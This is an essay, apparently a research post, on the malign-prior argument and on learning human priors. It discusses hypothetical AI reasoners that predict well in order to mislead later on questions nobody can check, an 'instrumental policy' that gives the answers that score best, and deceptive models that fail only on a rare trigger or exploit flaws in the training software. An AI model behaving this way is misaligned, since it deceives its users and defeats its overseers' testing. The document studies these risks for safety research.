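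One of them defended a predictor that gives equal weight to every program of N bits and stops each one after T steps. Short programs still have an advantage, because a program that uses only its first k bits appears once with every possible ending and so makes up a fraction 2^(−k) of the total. The post *Proof idea* sketches a loss bound like the universal predictor's for predictors with limited time and memory, and lists its proof's status as "Seems doable?".

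The critic replied that the time limit would usually exclude the intended hypothesis, since simulating our universe takes enormous computation. The predictor would then work only because it had searched a huge space of programs and found one that happened to predict well. The critic thought this program might well be a more efficient induction algorithm with a more sensible prior.

This did not bother the defender, who only wanted a computable predictor that worked. The defender added that scientists rarely simulate the world from its basic laws either, and that most science outside particle physics consists of finding better approximations. The critic answered that scientists judge a theory by its own complexity and ignore the complexity of the approximations they use to work out its consequences. Nobody, for example, counts the complexity of biologists' computer models against the theory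 of evolution. The critic saw no reason to trust that a program would generalise well or have no goals if it wasn't meant to describe the world.

The defender also said that a general inductor running some predictor would almost never be the shortest way to write that predictor. The critic disagreed, and thought that even a moderately complex world could take more bits to describe than many kinds of inductor.

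Both claims can be true. If a program contains an inductor and a finished predictor, deleting the inductor makes it shorter. But an inductor can also learn the predictor from the data, so that the program doesn't have to contain the predictor. In the inequality above, a is then the inductor's length and m is the loss it incurs while learning. The inductor is worth including if it learns efficiently enough to save more than its own length. Neither commenter estimated whether a realistic inductor would do so.

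The time limit does make the inductor's task harder. The outer predictor may run up to 2^N programs for T steps each, while an inductor inside one of these programs has only T steps in total, so it can't repeat the outer search and needs a much more efficient algorithm. A reply to nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* accepts that a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it, but adds that nearly every problem has algorithms of very different efficiency. Long multiplication and repeated addition, for example, give the same product but can take very different numbers of steps. This makes it plausible that some efficient inductor would fit within the limit, but it doesn't follow that the inductor would have goals.

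### Questions nobody can check

A user who only needed good predictions might not care whether they came from a reasoner inside the system. Christiano worries that such a reasoner may be good at the questions it was trained on but bad at others that people care about. He also worries that it may predict well only as a means to something else.

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) explains how training could produce bad answers. Suppose engineers have a model that accurately predicts what Alice will say, and they want to know whether she is actually happy. They train the model further, rewarding correct answers where they can check them and plausible, consistent answers elsewhere. They hope to get a model that translates what it already represents about Alice's mind into words. But they could instead get a model that works out which answer will score best and gives it. Christiano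 calls this the instrumental policy.

The instrumental policy is also correct whenever the engineers can check, because correct answers score best. When they can't check, it may outscore the honest model, since a good story is sometimes more believable than the truth. The training data therefore cannot favour the honest model, so the choice depends on the prior. Christiano expects the instrumental policy to be simpler. It only has to replace one question with another, while the honest model needs new machinery to turn its representations into statements people understand. If the replacement took 50 bits and the new machinery 500, a prior based on length would favour the instrumental policy by 450 bits.

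The instrumental policy takes more computation, though, because it has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. A prior that penalised computation might therefore favour honesty. Christiano thought this could help in combination with other measures, but he doubted that builders could simply choose the model that needs the least computation, instead of the simplest one, and still have a competitive system.

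Sometimes the only problem is that nobody has asked for the knowledge in a form people can use. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world with machine learning but without Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. They can check the predictions by looking at the sky, but they may still learn nothing about gravity from the model.

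Christiano argues that a poor prior may be a larger handicap for some goals than for others, even if all AI systems use neural networks because those are what works, whether or not the systems serve people. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can count paperclips, whereas a system that helps people flourish has to determine whether a plan really leaves them better off, which may be impossible for anyone to check.

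Christiano compares people who rely only on checkable facts to a company that makes every decision by testing two options and keeping the one that scores better on an easily measured quantity. Its code would become unmaintainable, and it would lose its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators, because the tests would not measure any of these problems. He expects people who manage AI systems this way to lose influence to systems that can use all the relevant information. AI systems can be dangerous as long as some ambitious goal is checkable, even if people lack access to the particular kind of information that safety requires.

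Christiano's other worry is that a reasoner might mislead on purpose. Many different goals would give a reasoner a motive to predict well for a time, so that people keep relying on it. Some of these goals may take fewer bits to specify than a sincere interest in accurate prediction. A reasoner with such a goal could wait for a question whose answer people can't check before misleading them, like the malign agents in his reply to Wentworth.

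He was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice, but he called them huge obstacles in theory and saw a reasonable chance that they would cause real trouble. He also doubted that the universal prior's malignity matters much in realistic cases. The two views are compatible, because that doubt was about an uncomputable ideal, while these worries also cover systems people train. If he is right about both, the practical case for a better prior rests mainly on how trained systems answer questions when people can't check the answers, and distant civilisations add little to it.

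### Better by whose standard

Christiano had considered many ways to limit the damage from a wrong prior. By 2020 he preferred to give the system the right prior from the start. If a reasoner takes 100 bits to describe and its prior is no better than the system's own, the direct model has 2^100 times the reasoner's weight, so the reasoner has almost no influence.

No real system can have an ideal prior, so Christiano asks for one that is as good as possible given the limits of the learning process. The system should not be able to learn a new prior that predictably outperforms the one it started with. If it can, a better prior was achievable, and its builders cannot blame a lack of computing power. He also expects a system that meets this standard to be more stable. People who use an inferior method have to keep guarding against a more efficient replacement, which he describes as an uphill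 struggle.

The word "predictably" has to refer to someone's expectations. If the data are drawn from a given prior, that prior does at least as well on average as any rival, by the inequality that Christiano applied to the inhabitants' bets. This is true even of the prior built on the clumsy language, so competitiveness is only a real requirement once someone has said whose expectations count.

Christiano says the expectations are those of our real, endorsed prior, H. If H generates the data x, the average of log(H(x)/P(x)) for a prior P is zero when P equals H and greater than zero otherwise. With unlimited computing power, H is therefore the most competitive prior by its own standard. The argument about interpreters and reasoners supports a competitive prior, and this prior is human only because Christiano chose a human standard.

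That choice makes some sense, since people who compare priors have to rely on their own judgement of what the world is probably like. But the weights inside the system depend on the data it actually receives, whatever people expected. Suppose the builders give it a prior they fully endorse, under which the direct model takes 200 bits to describe. Suppose also that a reasoner, which itself takes 100 bits to describe, has a prior under which the same model takes only 60. The indirect model then takes 160 bits and has about a trillion times as much weight as the direct one. The reasoner dominates because its prior is better than the human prior the builders chose. Christiano could reply that people who thought for longer would have found the better prior and endorsed it. This saves the principle, but it makes the endorsed prior even harder to know.

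Human priors may well be worse in this way. One commenter on Christiano's proposal for learning a prior objected that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. The reply was that no source of priors is better than a person's best judgement with assistance.

A non-human prior could also agree with H on every question that anyone can check, but differ on whether a design nobody will build is safe. By the standard of H, its answers to such questions would score worse on average, but nobody can score them, so neither prior will ever outperform the other on the data. To prefer H here, people need the further premise that their considered judgement is a better guide to uncheckable questions. Good predictions elsewhere may be some evidence for that premise, but they cannot confirm it.

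Even a good match to H would not determine how the system arrives at its answers. In practice, a trained model would have to approximate the prior, and that model might be a reasoner that answers as people would only while doing so serves its own goals. A better prior removes one advantage such a reasoner could have, but training might still produce one.

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, locates the problem elsewhere. To illustrate the point about Cartesian reasoners that persuaded Wyeth, she imagines a highly intelligent being that wizards have summoned to save their world. The being cannot explain why it is this being and not a milkmaid, so it infers that simulators exist and sets out to do what they want.

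Kosoy thinks the attack requires a reasoner that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses about its own observations (Cartesian reasoning), and is intelligent enough to estimate what civilisations in simple universes want. She thinks every powerful reasoner needs a preference for simplicity, and that it would be dangerous to count on reasoners being too weak to make the estimate. A robust defence therefore probably means giving up Cartesian reasoning. If she is right, a better prior over the same kind of hypotheses may not be enough.

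But a human prior might remove much of the same advantage. If it already favours hypotheses on which the reasoner exists and its choices matter, simulators gain nothing by making the anthropic update. People who predict a camera's output usually know that a camera on Earth produces it, and a prior that includes this knowledge removes much of the complexity penalty for the intended hypothesis's pointer. People learned this from experience, so this advantage differs from the improvement by pure thought that Christiano describes.

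The remedy also assumes that people would not, on reflection, give substantial weight to simulators. If they did, a system with their prior would do the same. Christiano says it seems absurd to infer that the world is a rational agent's dream, because there is no reason to think the agent would give the real world a higher probability than the right prior does. He grants that the argument about simulations is quite subtle, but he thinks this intuition is basically right.

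## A human who reasons about being simulated

A system with the human prior will give simulators about as much weight as people would. Christiano expects that to be very little, but some people who have thought hard about simulations believe they are probably in one. Others find the idea far-fetched, perhaps only because they haven't followed the argument far enough. A human prior would give lasting protection only if people had a better reason for doubt than not having thought the argument through.

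### The Holy One

In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy imagines a summoned being that wakes without memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by seven wizards who call it the Holy One. They explain that a failed spell has weakened the fabric of their world, and that creatures from outside will soon break through and destroy everything. The being notices that it badly wants to help whoever summoned it, probably because of a trick in the summoning spell. It is so intelligent that it soon understands the local physics far better than the wizards do, and repairing the damage looks easy.

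The being wants a theory that explains its own observations, which depend on who it is as well as on the laws of nature. The laws still don't explain why it woke up as the Holy One and not as a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. So it invents "metacosmology", the study of which universes have simple laws and intelligent life, and what the civilisations in them tend to want. It can't predict any of these universes in detail, but it can estimate averages.

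Judging by the averages, many civilisations would simulate a world like this one, concentrating on the Holy One's point of view so that the Holy One would conclude that it is in a simulation. This hypothesis does little to explain the world's laws, but it does explain why the being is the Holy One. The being decides that the simulators are its real summoners and sets out to satisfy them. In an alternative ending, it estimates how they will alter the simulation and so expects events that break the apparent laws of nature.

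Unlike the first ending, the second doesn't depend on what the being wants, so even a system that only made predictions could give the wizards false forecasts.

Kosoy wrote the story because she thought Xu had attributed too much of the problem to the universal prior's strangeness. Xu suggested that the danger might not matter in the real world because the prior is so hard to compute. But the Holy One never uses the universal prior. Kosoy thinks the danger comes from its preference for simple explanations, its Cartesian standpoint and its having enough reasoning power for metacosmology. Her story is informal, and she left for later the theory a formal analysis would need, which would cover reasoners who cannot precisely simulate the universes they are considering.

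### How far people resemble the Holy One

People clearly prefer simple explanations, even if they don't measure simplicity by program length. It is less clear that they share the Holy One's standpoint.

LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes this standpoint using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that relies on the universal prior to choose its actions. AIXI interacts with its environment only by receiving sensory bits and sending action bits, but a computer running an approximation of it would be a physical object in the world it was trying to learn about. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that this mismatch causes the failures critics expect. They focus on a variant of AIXI that models its actions and observations as a single sequence drawn from the universal prior.

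Humans also have only their own experience to go on, but nearly all believe they have bodies in a world that would continue without them. They took much longer to accept that their minds are part of that world. Wyeth notes that people survived for thousands of years as dualists, and suspects that evolution dealt with some of the practical dangers of dualism in other ways, such as pain.

Kosoy speculates about how a Cartesian reasoner could learn to think of itself as part of the world. One of its hypotheses could itself be a reasoner that starts from a physical world and aims to make itself as probable as possible. This inner reasoner has to use less computation than the one that contains it, so it works less well. People may therefore rely on it only for subjects that need it. Kosoy wonders whether this is why science took so long to get going, and why people resisted heliocentrism and evolution.

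If Kosoy is right, people's belief in a physical world does not make the human prior safe. That prior would already contain an agent with its own aim, and a machine that learned physics in the same way would contain another agent with a different aim. She thinks the two could seriously conflict, although she has no detailed example and warns that she may be confused.

Nobody has the reasoning power that metacosmology requires. We know of one inhabited planet and cannot say how many civilisations run simulations, let alone what they want. Still, the reasoner does not have to run the simulators' universe. Christiano objected that a system makes terrible use of its resources if it finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself. Kosoy answered that the system would only infer what the simulators would do, which need not waste resources.

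### Loyalty to the wizards

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, replied that the Holy One does not think like a person. People don't usually have a single abstract wish to help whoever summoned them. They learn from many examples which things are good, and come to associate goodness with the concepts that fit those examples. A human in the chalk circle would want to help El'Azar, the wizards' leader, help the summoner, and save the world. Normally the same actions would serve all three wishes. If the human began to suspect that El'Azar was not the real summoner, the wishes would conflict. Byrnes expected the human to act on the concrete wish to help El'Azar, and was confident that no metacosmological argument could motivate him to stab his own family.

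Kosoy asked him to suppose that metacosmology had made him highly confident that he was in a simulation, and that unless he stabbed his family, the simulators would send them all to hell. If he did stab them, they would come back to life and everyone would go to heaven. She pointed out that surgeons already cut patients open for the patients' own good, and that some people do counterintuitive things because they believe in heaven and hell. A man who loves his family acts on what he thinks will happen to them, so a false belief can lead him to harm them.

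Byrnes granted that these were good points but still had doubts about the belief itself. He found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument of this kind. Even if everything within the argument pointed to a simulation, he would still wonder whether he should be thinking about metacosmology. He also suspected that people who do strange things for religious reasons usually have more direct motives, such as hearing a voice in their head or wanting to fit in.

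Such doubts do more to prevent a drastic act than to protect a forecast. Someone who was 95 per cent sure that the simulators' threat was real might still refuse to kill their family, because a 5 per cent chance of murdering them for nothing is far too high. But a forecaster with the same beliefs would mostly predict whatever the simulators were likely to do. The forecast would be safe only if the doubts were strong enough to make simulators improbable.

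Byrnes suggested designing a system that notices when its motives conflict and either keeps looking for a plan that satisfies them all or stops to ask a human. Kosoy objected that if every tiny conflict made the system pause, it would always be pausing. If its designers allowed some margin, the malign hypotheses would win, because they are astronomically more probable from a Cartesian standpoint. Christiano similarly thought that confidence thresholds would fail once malign hypotheses had more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, a lead of about 30 bits.

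Byrnes then applied the argument to Kosoy herself, who had presumably not spent much time on metacosmology. If more study would convince her of the simulators' story, then on reflection she was on the attackers' side. If it would not, then a smart general-purpose reasoner could evidently study the subject without believing the story, and an AI with human-like priors should be able to do the same.

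Kosoy replied that her disbelief came from not knowing metacosmology. She asked him to imagine that metacosmology explained the exact values of certain physical constants when no other theory could. If people resist only because they don't know metacosmology, they would stop resisting as they learned more.

She also argued that the attack depends on the reasoner's point of view. The simulation hypothesis is convincing to the Holy One, but a milkmaid can ask why anyone would target her. If the milkmaid does believe it, she may have a different class of simulators in mind. A person and an AI could both be open to attack and still reach different conclusions.

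This is a problem even if the AI copies the person's prior exactly. Suppose the milkmaid and the Holy One both begin with odds of 1,000 to 1 against simulators who target important reasoners. Suppose also that a reasoner is a million times as likely to find itself in the Holy One's position if such simulators exist. The Holy One's odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour, while the milkmaid has no such evidence to raise hers. An AI that makes decisions for millions of people is in the Holy One's position, whatever prior its builders choose. Byrnes's conclusion therefore requires the AI to share the person's position as well as the person's prior. Kosoy suspected that reasoners who start from a shared physical world would agree with each other, but she had not proved it.

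### When a justified belief is an attack

In an early discussion of the malign prior, one commenter argued that the problem arises in most realistic AI designs, because an AI can't emulate its whole environment and has to reason about it abstractly. If the AI has a compelling reason to think an alien superintelligence wants to simulate it, the AI should believe it is probably in the alien's simulation. The commenter thought any rational agent would act on such a belief, including a relatively rational human.

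In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth recalls that he used to find this line of thought reassuring. He thought that if simulators were as likely as the universal prior implies, they were part of the world as a good reasoner sees it, and calling their influence an attack would be odd.

He partly abandoned this position when he accepted that a predictor using the universal prior does not expect to run on a computer. The ordinary fact that it does run on one is therefore surprising under that prior, and the existence of simulators can explain it.

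Wyeth compares this to an argument that might persuade a dualist to believe in God. In that argument, it seems unlikely that you would be a conscious being and not a rock, so perhaps a conscious creator made the universe and takes a personal interest in you because you are like him. You would then need to work out what he wants, or he may overturn the natural order to punish you. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists", and adds that Descartes in a sense tried to argue this. But only a conscious being can wonder why it isn't a rock, so nobody who asks the question should be surprised to be conscious.

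Wyeth's change of mind gives us a way to tell an attack from a justified belief. A better prior would remove a predictor's belief in simulators if the predictor holds it because its prior makes ordinary facts look surprising. But a human prior would rightly support the belief if it rests on evidence that people would accept too. Kosoy put such a case to Christiano. Suppose the best explanation for the exact value of the fine structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, is that simulators like to simulate worlds with that value. She asked whether an AI would then be completely rational to reason about the world by reasoning about the simulators. A human prior therefore can't and shouldn't rule out simulators in advance of the evidence.

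Christiano called it absurd to infer that the world is a rational agent's dream. He was rejecting the argument that everyone should believe they are in a simulation because simulators are more likely than reality to produce realistic-looking worlds. The usual simulation argument is different because it relies on our being the kind of people someone is likely to simulate. Christiano did not mean that people should think simulations unlikely. When a reader asked about this, he answered that most people like us are in simulations if we simply count, leaving aside the difficulties that infinities cause. He thought the answer was unclear with a more realistic weighting.

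The reader doubted that a more realistic weighting would change the result. We also seem to live at a special time in history, when one would expect most simulations to take place, whereas most minds outside simulations may live much later. Christiano did not expect to settle the matter in that thread.

People's intuitions may be a poor guide here. The same reader thought that we find the dream hypothesis absurd mainly because we have learned to distrust anything that sounds like a mystic or someone on drugs. Another reader pointed out that our instincts about simulators evolved without any evidence about them, so they could be right only by luck. Someone replied that natural selection put little pressure on mathematical or philosophical ability either, yet people get those subjects right more often than they would by chance. This gives the intuition some weight, but far less than people's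 judgement has on questions where they can find out that they were wrong.

### Believing it and betting against it

Matolcsi's simpler argument is about a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict the most likely observations. Humanity must either go to war with neighbouring aliens or give up territory. People ask the oracle how likely their president would be to approve of each choice ten years later. By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the aliens' demands are unjust, so war should look better.

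The oracle reasons that a civilisation could, with little computing power, run millions of short simulations containing only an oracle at a moment like this. It concludes that it is probably in one of them, and that the simulators want to influence real oracles that reason the same way. It estimates that simulators share the aliens' values more often than humanity's. It therefore expects them to show a disapproving president after advice to fight and a contented one after advice to yield, so it honestly reports that the president is more likely to approve if humanity yields.

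In this version, the simulators can live in a universe like ours rather than one with a very short program, provided that they run enough simulations and that we count each one. The universal prior does not automatically give more weight to more copies, so the argument depends on how one weights observers. Matolcsi grants that counting makes no sense in an infinite universe without some such weighting. He finds it natural to favour universes with short descriptions, but "wacky" to favour moments within a universe because their descriptions are short. A friend who accepts that rule once told him that humanity had benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because this made our experiences easier to point to. Matolcsi has no better rule to offer, so even a careful person's prior may not settle how much weight simulators deserve.

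One reader objected that you can't infer the simulators' values from being in a simulation, since any values are compatible with it. Matolcsi expected a superintelligence with a lot of computing power to learn at least something about them. He also thought all simulators would share an interest in people handing power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them.

Matolcsi blames the oracle's bad advice partly on its point of view. A farmer on the border has little reason to think he is in a simulation aimed at oracles, because the simulators would not need to simulate him in any detail. But Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. Even an oracle that shared the farmer's probabilities would be exploitable, because many of the most important decisions probably come while a civilisation still lives on one planet, and simulating a whole planet takes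 few resources compared with those the decisions control.

Matolcsi applies the argument to himself. Simulators may be very interested in how young civilisations think about simulations, but people on Earth spend hardly any time on the subject. He therefore thinks that anyone thinking about it, including himself as he wrote, is probably in a small simulation made to study such thinking. When he is on the beach, he puts the probability below 50 per cent. His reported probability changes with what he is doing, so it is hard to say what a system would copy if it copied his prior.

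He says that none of this should change how he lives. He thinks there is a decent chance that he will see a message of thanks in the sky before the simulators end his simulation, but he would turn down a $100 bet that he will see one, because money is worth little to him if he is about to disappear. As an invented example, suppose he is 99.9 per cent sure that he is in a small simulation, and that his choices matter a million times as much if he is not. The real world then has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 in his decisions, and the simulation has a weight of about 1, so he would act as if he were in the real world despite being almost sure that he isn't.

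Someone who copied only his actions would see no sign of the belief, but if asked what he expected to see next, he would say that the simulation might end.

### What a more capable reasoner would keep

If people resist simulators because their prior is correct, they should resist more strongly as they become more capable, because they would see more clearly why the simulators' story is unlikely. Builders would then have good reason to copy the human prior. Christiano's intuition supports this possibility. But Matolcsi, after thinking about the question at length, reached the opposite view about his own situation, and Kosoy expects more knowledge to make the simulators' story more convincing. A correct prior would also have to apply to a reasoner in the Holy One's position, which people have no experience of.

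People may also resist because they can't carry the reasoning far enough. This protects a system that copies the probabilities people report today, as long as it does not reason further than they did. Proposals that aim for the prior people would endorse on reflection lose this protection, since reflection might include the metacosmology that Kosoy has in mind.

Byrnes hoped to keep some of that safety by training a system to dislike rebuilding its whole picture of the world on arguments about its own existence, and to ask a human whenever such reasoning seemed useful anyway. He thought this might be enough for a superhuman system that helps people build its successors, but perhaps not for whatever eventually runs the world. Kosoy could imagine something similar but thought it would not be easy. Someone in the early discussion suggested that an AI could simply discount simulation hypotheses.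 The reply was that designers would first have to specify formally which hypotheses count as simulation hypotheses, and that nobody knew how.

Some people might find the argument convincing and still refuse to act on it. One of Matolcsi's readers argued that an agent who took such reasoning seriously could not survive, because anyone could demand $5 from it by threatening to simulate everyone on Earth in endless torture, then keep demanding more until it had nothing left. People don't pay, and the reader expected developers to train AI systems to refuse too, long before the systems were superhuman. This vulnerability to extortion explains why refusal is so common, but it doesn't make the underlying beliefs false.

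A reader of Wyeth's post defended refusal as a policy, arguing that simulators will try to corrupt a prior only if its owner would give in, so the owner should not give in. Another reader replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any policy, and these beliefs come from its prior. The agent may not recognize a malign hypothesis as malign, and may simply predict that almost everything it could do will end in disaster. It can't set its beliefs aside on the grounds that simulators have corrupted them, since that is also a belief.

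Matolcsi's weighting by stakes avoids part of this difficulty, because he can expect simulators to interfere and still act for the sake of the world outside the simulation. Christiano drew a similar distinction when he told Kosoy that malign hypotheses might dominate predictions about his own experiences without dominating what he morally values. If an agent already knows its goals and judges its actions by their consequences, greater ability need not weaken its refusal.

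An AI that still has to learn what people want is less secure. The commenter in the early discussion described an AI that infers human values by watching humans. A superintelligence called Mu could convince it that it is watching "mumans", who only pretend to be human and really have Mu's values. The AI would then serve Mu, even if it weighted every decision by its stakes. A system whose only task is to predict can't fall back on refusing, because its users want the probability itself.

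## A model trained to copy human forecasts

The most direct way to give a predictor human probabilities is to have people make the forecasts. Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) begins with a dataset D of past questions with known answers and a new set of questions, D*, that somebody needs answered. D might cover the last few years, and D* the years ahead.

Engineers would normally fit a neural network to D and apply it to D*. But many networks fit D about equally well and give different answers on D*, so the forecasts depend on which one the training method selects. That may be the network with the smallest weights or the one that is easiest to find. Christiano points out that neither rule produces anything close to what an ideal human would believe after studying D.

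Suppose D contains ten years of hospital records, and D* contains 11,000 questions about admissions next winter, when doctors will use a new vaccine for the first time. The records don't show how the vaccine will affect admissions, but a person who has read them and knows how vaccines work can make a sensible estimate.

In Christiano's first case, both sets are small and human-level forecasts are good enough. The hospital can hire someone to read all of D and then forecast every question in D*, without machine learning.

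In the second case, D* is too large for this, but a person can still learn what matters from D. The hospital picks 1,000 of the new questions at random and pays people to forecast them. It trains a model to predict their forecasts, then uses the model for the other 10,000 questions. The model learns from forecasts, not outcomes, which nobody knows yet.

This model copies the probabilities people report, including their mistakes. People forecasting hospital admissions are unlikely to consider what simulators want, so a faithful copy of their forecasts is unlikely to be influenced by it.

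### Why a random sample helps

Christiano wrote that the generalisation now comes entirely from human beliefs. Nisan, a commenter, explained that people generalise from D to D*, so training only has to extend a representative sample of D* to the rest. Vaccine questions make up about the same share of the 1,000 sampled questions as of the other 10,000, so the model, unlike a network trained on D, has seen how people answer them.

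The hospital can also measure how closely the model copies people. Suppose people forecast another 1,000 randomly chosen questions, which the hospital keeps out of training. It records the gap between the model's probability and the human's on each question, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average gap on these questions is within about 0.043 of the average over the whole pool.

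This holds whatever prior the model has, even a malign one, as long as the test questions are a random sample and were not used in training. A network trained on D has no comparable guarantee. The hospital could test it on any number of old questions without learning how much it will differ from human judgement on the new vaccine.

### The copying model's own prior

A reader called ESRogs asked whether the same problem had come back "at one remove", since the model that predicts the forecasters is still a neural network with the same strange prior. Christiano replied that the developers can collect as many samples from D* as they like, and that neural networks work well on questions from the distribution they were trained on.

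Another commenter, wangscarpet, noted that two networks with different designs, trained on the same forecasts, would almost certainly disagree on some questions. Some of the generalisation must therefore come from the design. Christiano had explained elsewhere in the discussion that he meant generalisation from one distribution to another. The test also limits the average disagreement, because if each network is within 0.02 of the human forecasts on average, the two are within 0.04 of each other on average.

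A good average can still hide a disastrous exception. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, imagined a model that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. It can't tell training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. With 1,000 training answers and 10,000 answers in use, that is a chance of 1 in 10,000 per question:

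chance of no bad answer in training = (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

chance of at least one bad answer in use = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The model has about a 57 per cent chance of getting through training without failing and then failing in use. A failure rate of about 1 in 4,200 would raise this to 72 per cent, the maximum for any constant rate. If people answered 10,000 questions and the model only 1,000, the maximum would be about 3.5 per cent, but people would then be doing most of the work the model was supposed to save them.

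Training barely penalises such a model. Over all 1,000 answers, it loses only log(1/0.905), or about 0.14 bits, relative to a faithful copy. If the network's prior favours it by even one bit, it remains more probable than the faithful copy after training. ESRogs's worry is therefore justified for rare answers, because the human forecasts have little effect on them and the outcome depends largely on the network's own prior.

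Christiano accepted that the method only secures average quality, and that developers need some other way to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. He still thought it was a real advance. Without human forecasts for D*, developers have no way to tell a good answer from a bad one, so finding the model's strangest answers would not help them. With the second method, they can ask a person to forecast any question that worries them. Christiano's aim was to leave only a robustness problem, which some extension of adversarial training might solve. (Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model fail, then training on them.)

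AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sided with Kokotajlo. He agreed that samples from the questions a model will really face help a lot, because they ensure that it behaves correctly in the limit of infinite data. But he said that with finite data, training can still find a deceptive model that misbehaves some percentage of the time.

### When a good average is enough

Whether this matters depends on how much harm a single answer can do. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. This requires that developers can collect new data and retrain the system before it does anything irreversible.

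In his formal version, ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions that pass before developers can train on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose at most a constant times ρk√T compared with a system that serves its users properly. If ρ is 1, k is 100 and T is 100 million, then ρk√T is a million, or 0.01 per decision. But if one decision can cause a loss of a million, the average rises to 10,000 per decision, which makes the guarantee useless.

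The hospital may well be in the first situation. If one forecast leads it to order too few beds for a ward, it can order more. Copying would be much riskier if a single forecast could start a war.

Retraining also helps when the questions change. The model may do badly for a while but should then adapt. Christiano warns that even when stakes are low, things could go badly wrong through thousands of small steps if people can't understand what AI systems are doing. A model that copies human forecasts has some protection against this, because people can make the same forecasts themselves and compare.

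### Failures that wait for a signal

More testing makes random failures less likely. Vanessa Kosoy made this point in a discussion of Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which is about a learner that copies a person. If developers run a system in each of n test environments for as long as they intend to use it, the probability that it passes every test and then fails in use is at most about 1/n. This is because, if the n tests and the real run all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the only one that fails, so the real run has at most a 1/(n+1) chance of being that one. Kosoy thought that so much testing would take too many resources to be practical, but that less demanding methods might follow from the same idea.

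Hubinger answered that this works for random failures but not for a model that fails only under a particular condition. His example was RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors nobody is known to have found. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors will pass every test, because the testers can't include them. Kosoy proposed training the system entirely in artificial environments, on the assumption that the real world comes from the same distribution and so offers no such signal. Hubinger doubted that a system trained this way could compete. He expected useful systems to have access to internet text, from which they could work out the year and whether they were already in use.

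If the hospital writes all 11,000 questions in advance and picks the training questions at random, no signal separates them from the rest. A condition that holds for one question in 10,000 is as likely to hold for any given training question as for any given question in use, so Kokotajlo's calculation also applies here. But if new questions keep arriving during the winter, they may mention dates and events that no training question could have mentioned. Christiano acknowledged that in the real world the distribution will change between training and use.

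Someone might also choose questions to fool the model. Viktoria Malyasova asked whether an image classifier trained by Christiano's method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered to make it fail. Christiano said it would, because existing classifiers already learn to copy people's labels, and his method would leave them vulnerable for the same reason.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an early attempt to remove rare failures. The researchers tried to use a classifier to filter out any text from a language model in which someone got injured. People, some using a software tool, looked for failures that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on what they found. This kind of search can make failures rarer, but it can't find a failure whose trigger nobody can produce.

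### Learning a safe prior with an unsafe learner

The argument so far has assumed that training and testing work as intended. A commenter called Ofer doubted this, and thought that with enough training, the problems of the universal prior might appear during training itself. For example, a model might exploit a software flaw in the computer that trains it. The statistical guarantee would then be worthless, because it depends on an accurate record of the model's answers. This attack would be much harder than giving one bad forecast, and Ofer didn't suggest how likely it was.

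Another reader, Chantiel, asked how anyone could learn a prior they knew was safe if they started with one that might be malign. An agent that could influence a model through the network's prior would also have a reason to influence what the model learned about human priors. The learned prior could then look reasonable until the moment an error mattered most. Chantiel saw only two possible solutions. The learner might be too stupid to hide anything, or people might understand its inner workings well enough to verify that it was safe, though the agent would try to make it look safe.

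Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are much more optimistic about systems that copy people. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation and easy to tell apart from a human, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well. This is a strong reason to expect human-like behaviour most of the time. But Kokotajlo's model also imitates people very well by any average score, and it becomes easy to tell apart from a human only after it has given the catastrophic answer.

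Another argument from Cohen and Hutter also applies to rare failures. A deceptive imitator needs one part that works out what a human would do and another that decides whether to do it. During training, the second part always has to approve, which "a rock could do". They expect training to replace that part with something simpler or more useful, though they admit that the argument is not conclusive. If they are right, the network's prior and the training process both make the deceptive model less likely. The argument is weaker against a model that deviates at random, since that takes very little machinery.

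Cohen's 2021 paper offers a way to limit the damage without settling which kind of model the prior favours. His learner considers many models of the person it is copying, and it can ask the person what they would do when plausible models disagree. Cohen proves an upper limit on how likely an event can be with the learner in charge, if the event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout. The learner also asks less and less often. The proof requires the correct model of the person to have some prior probability. This is easier to arrange than the same condition for a correct model of the whole world, because the learner can be larger than the person it models.

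Christiano asked how many questions this would take. In his worst case, there are N models, only one of them correct, and N important decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. On every decision, then, one model disagrees with all the others and may be the correct one, so the learner has to ask the person every time. If the correct model starts with a probability of 1/N, the number of questions grows in proportion to N, which could be astronomically large.

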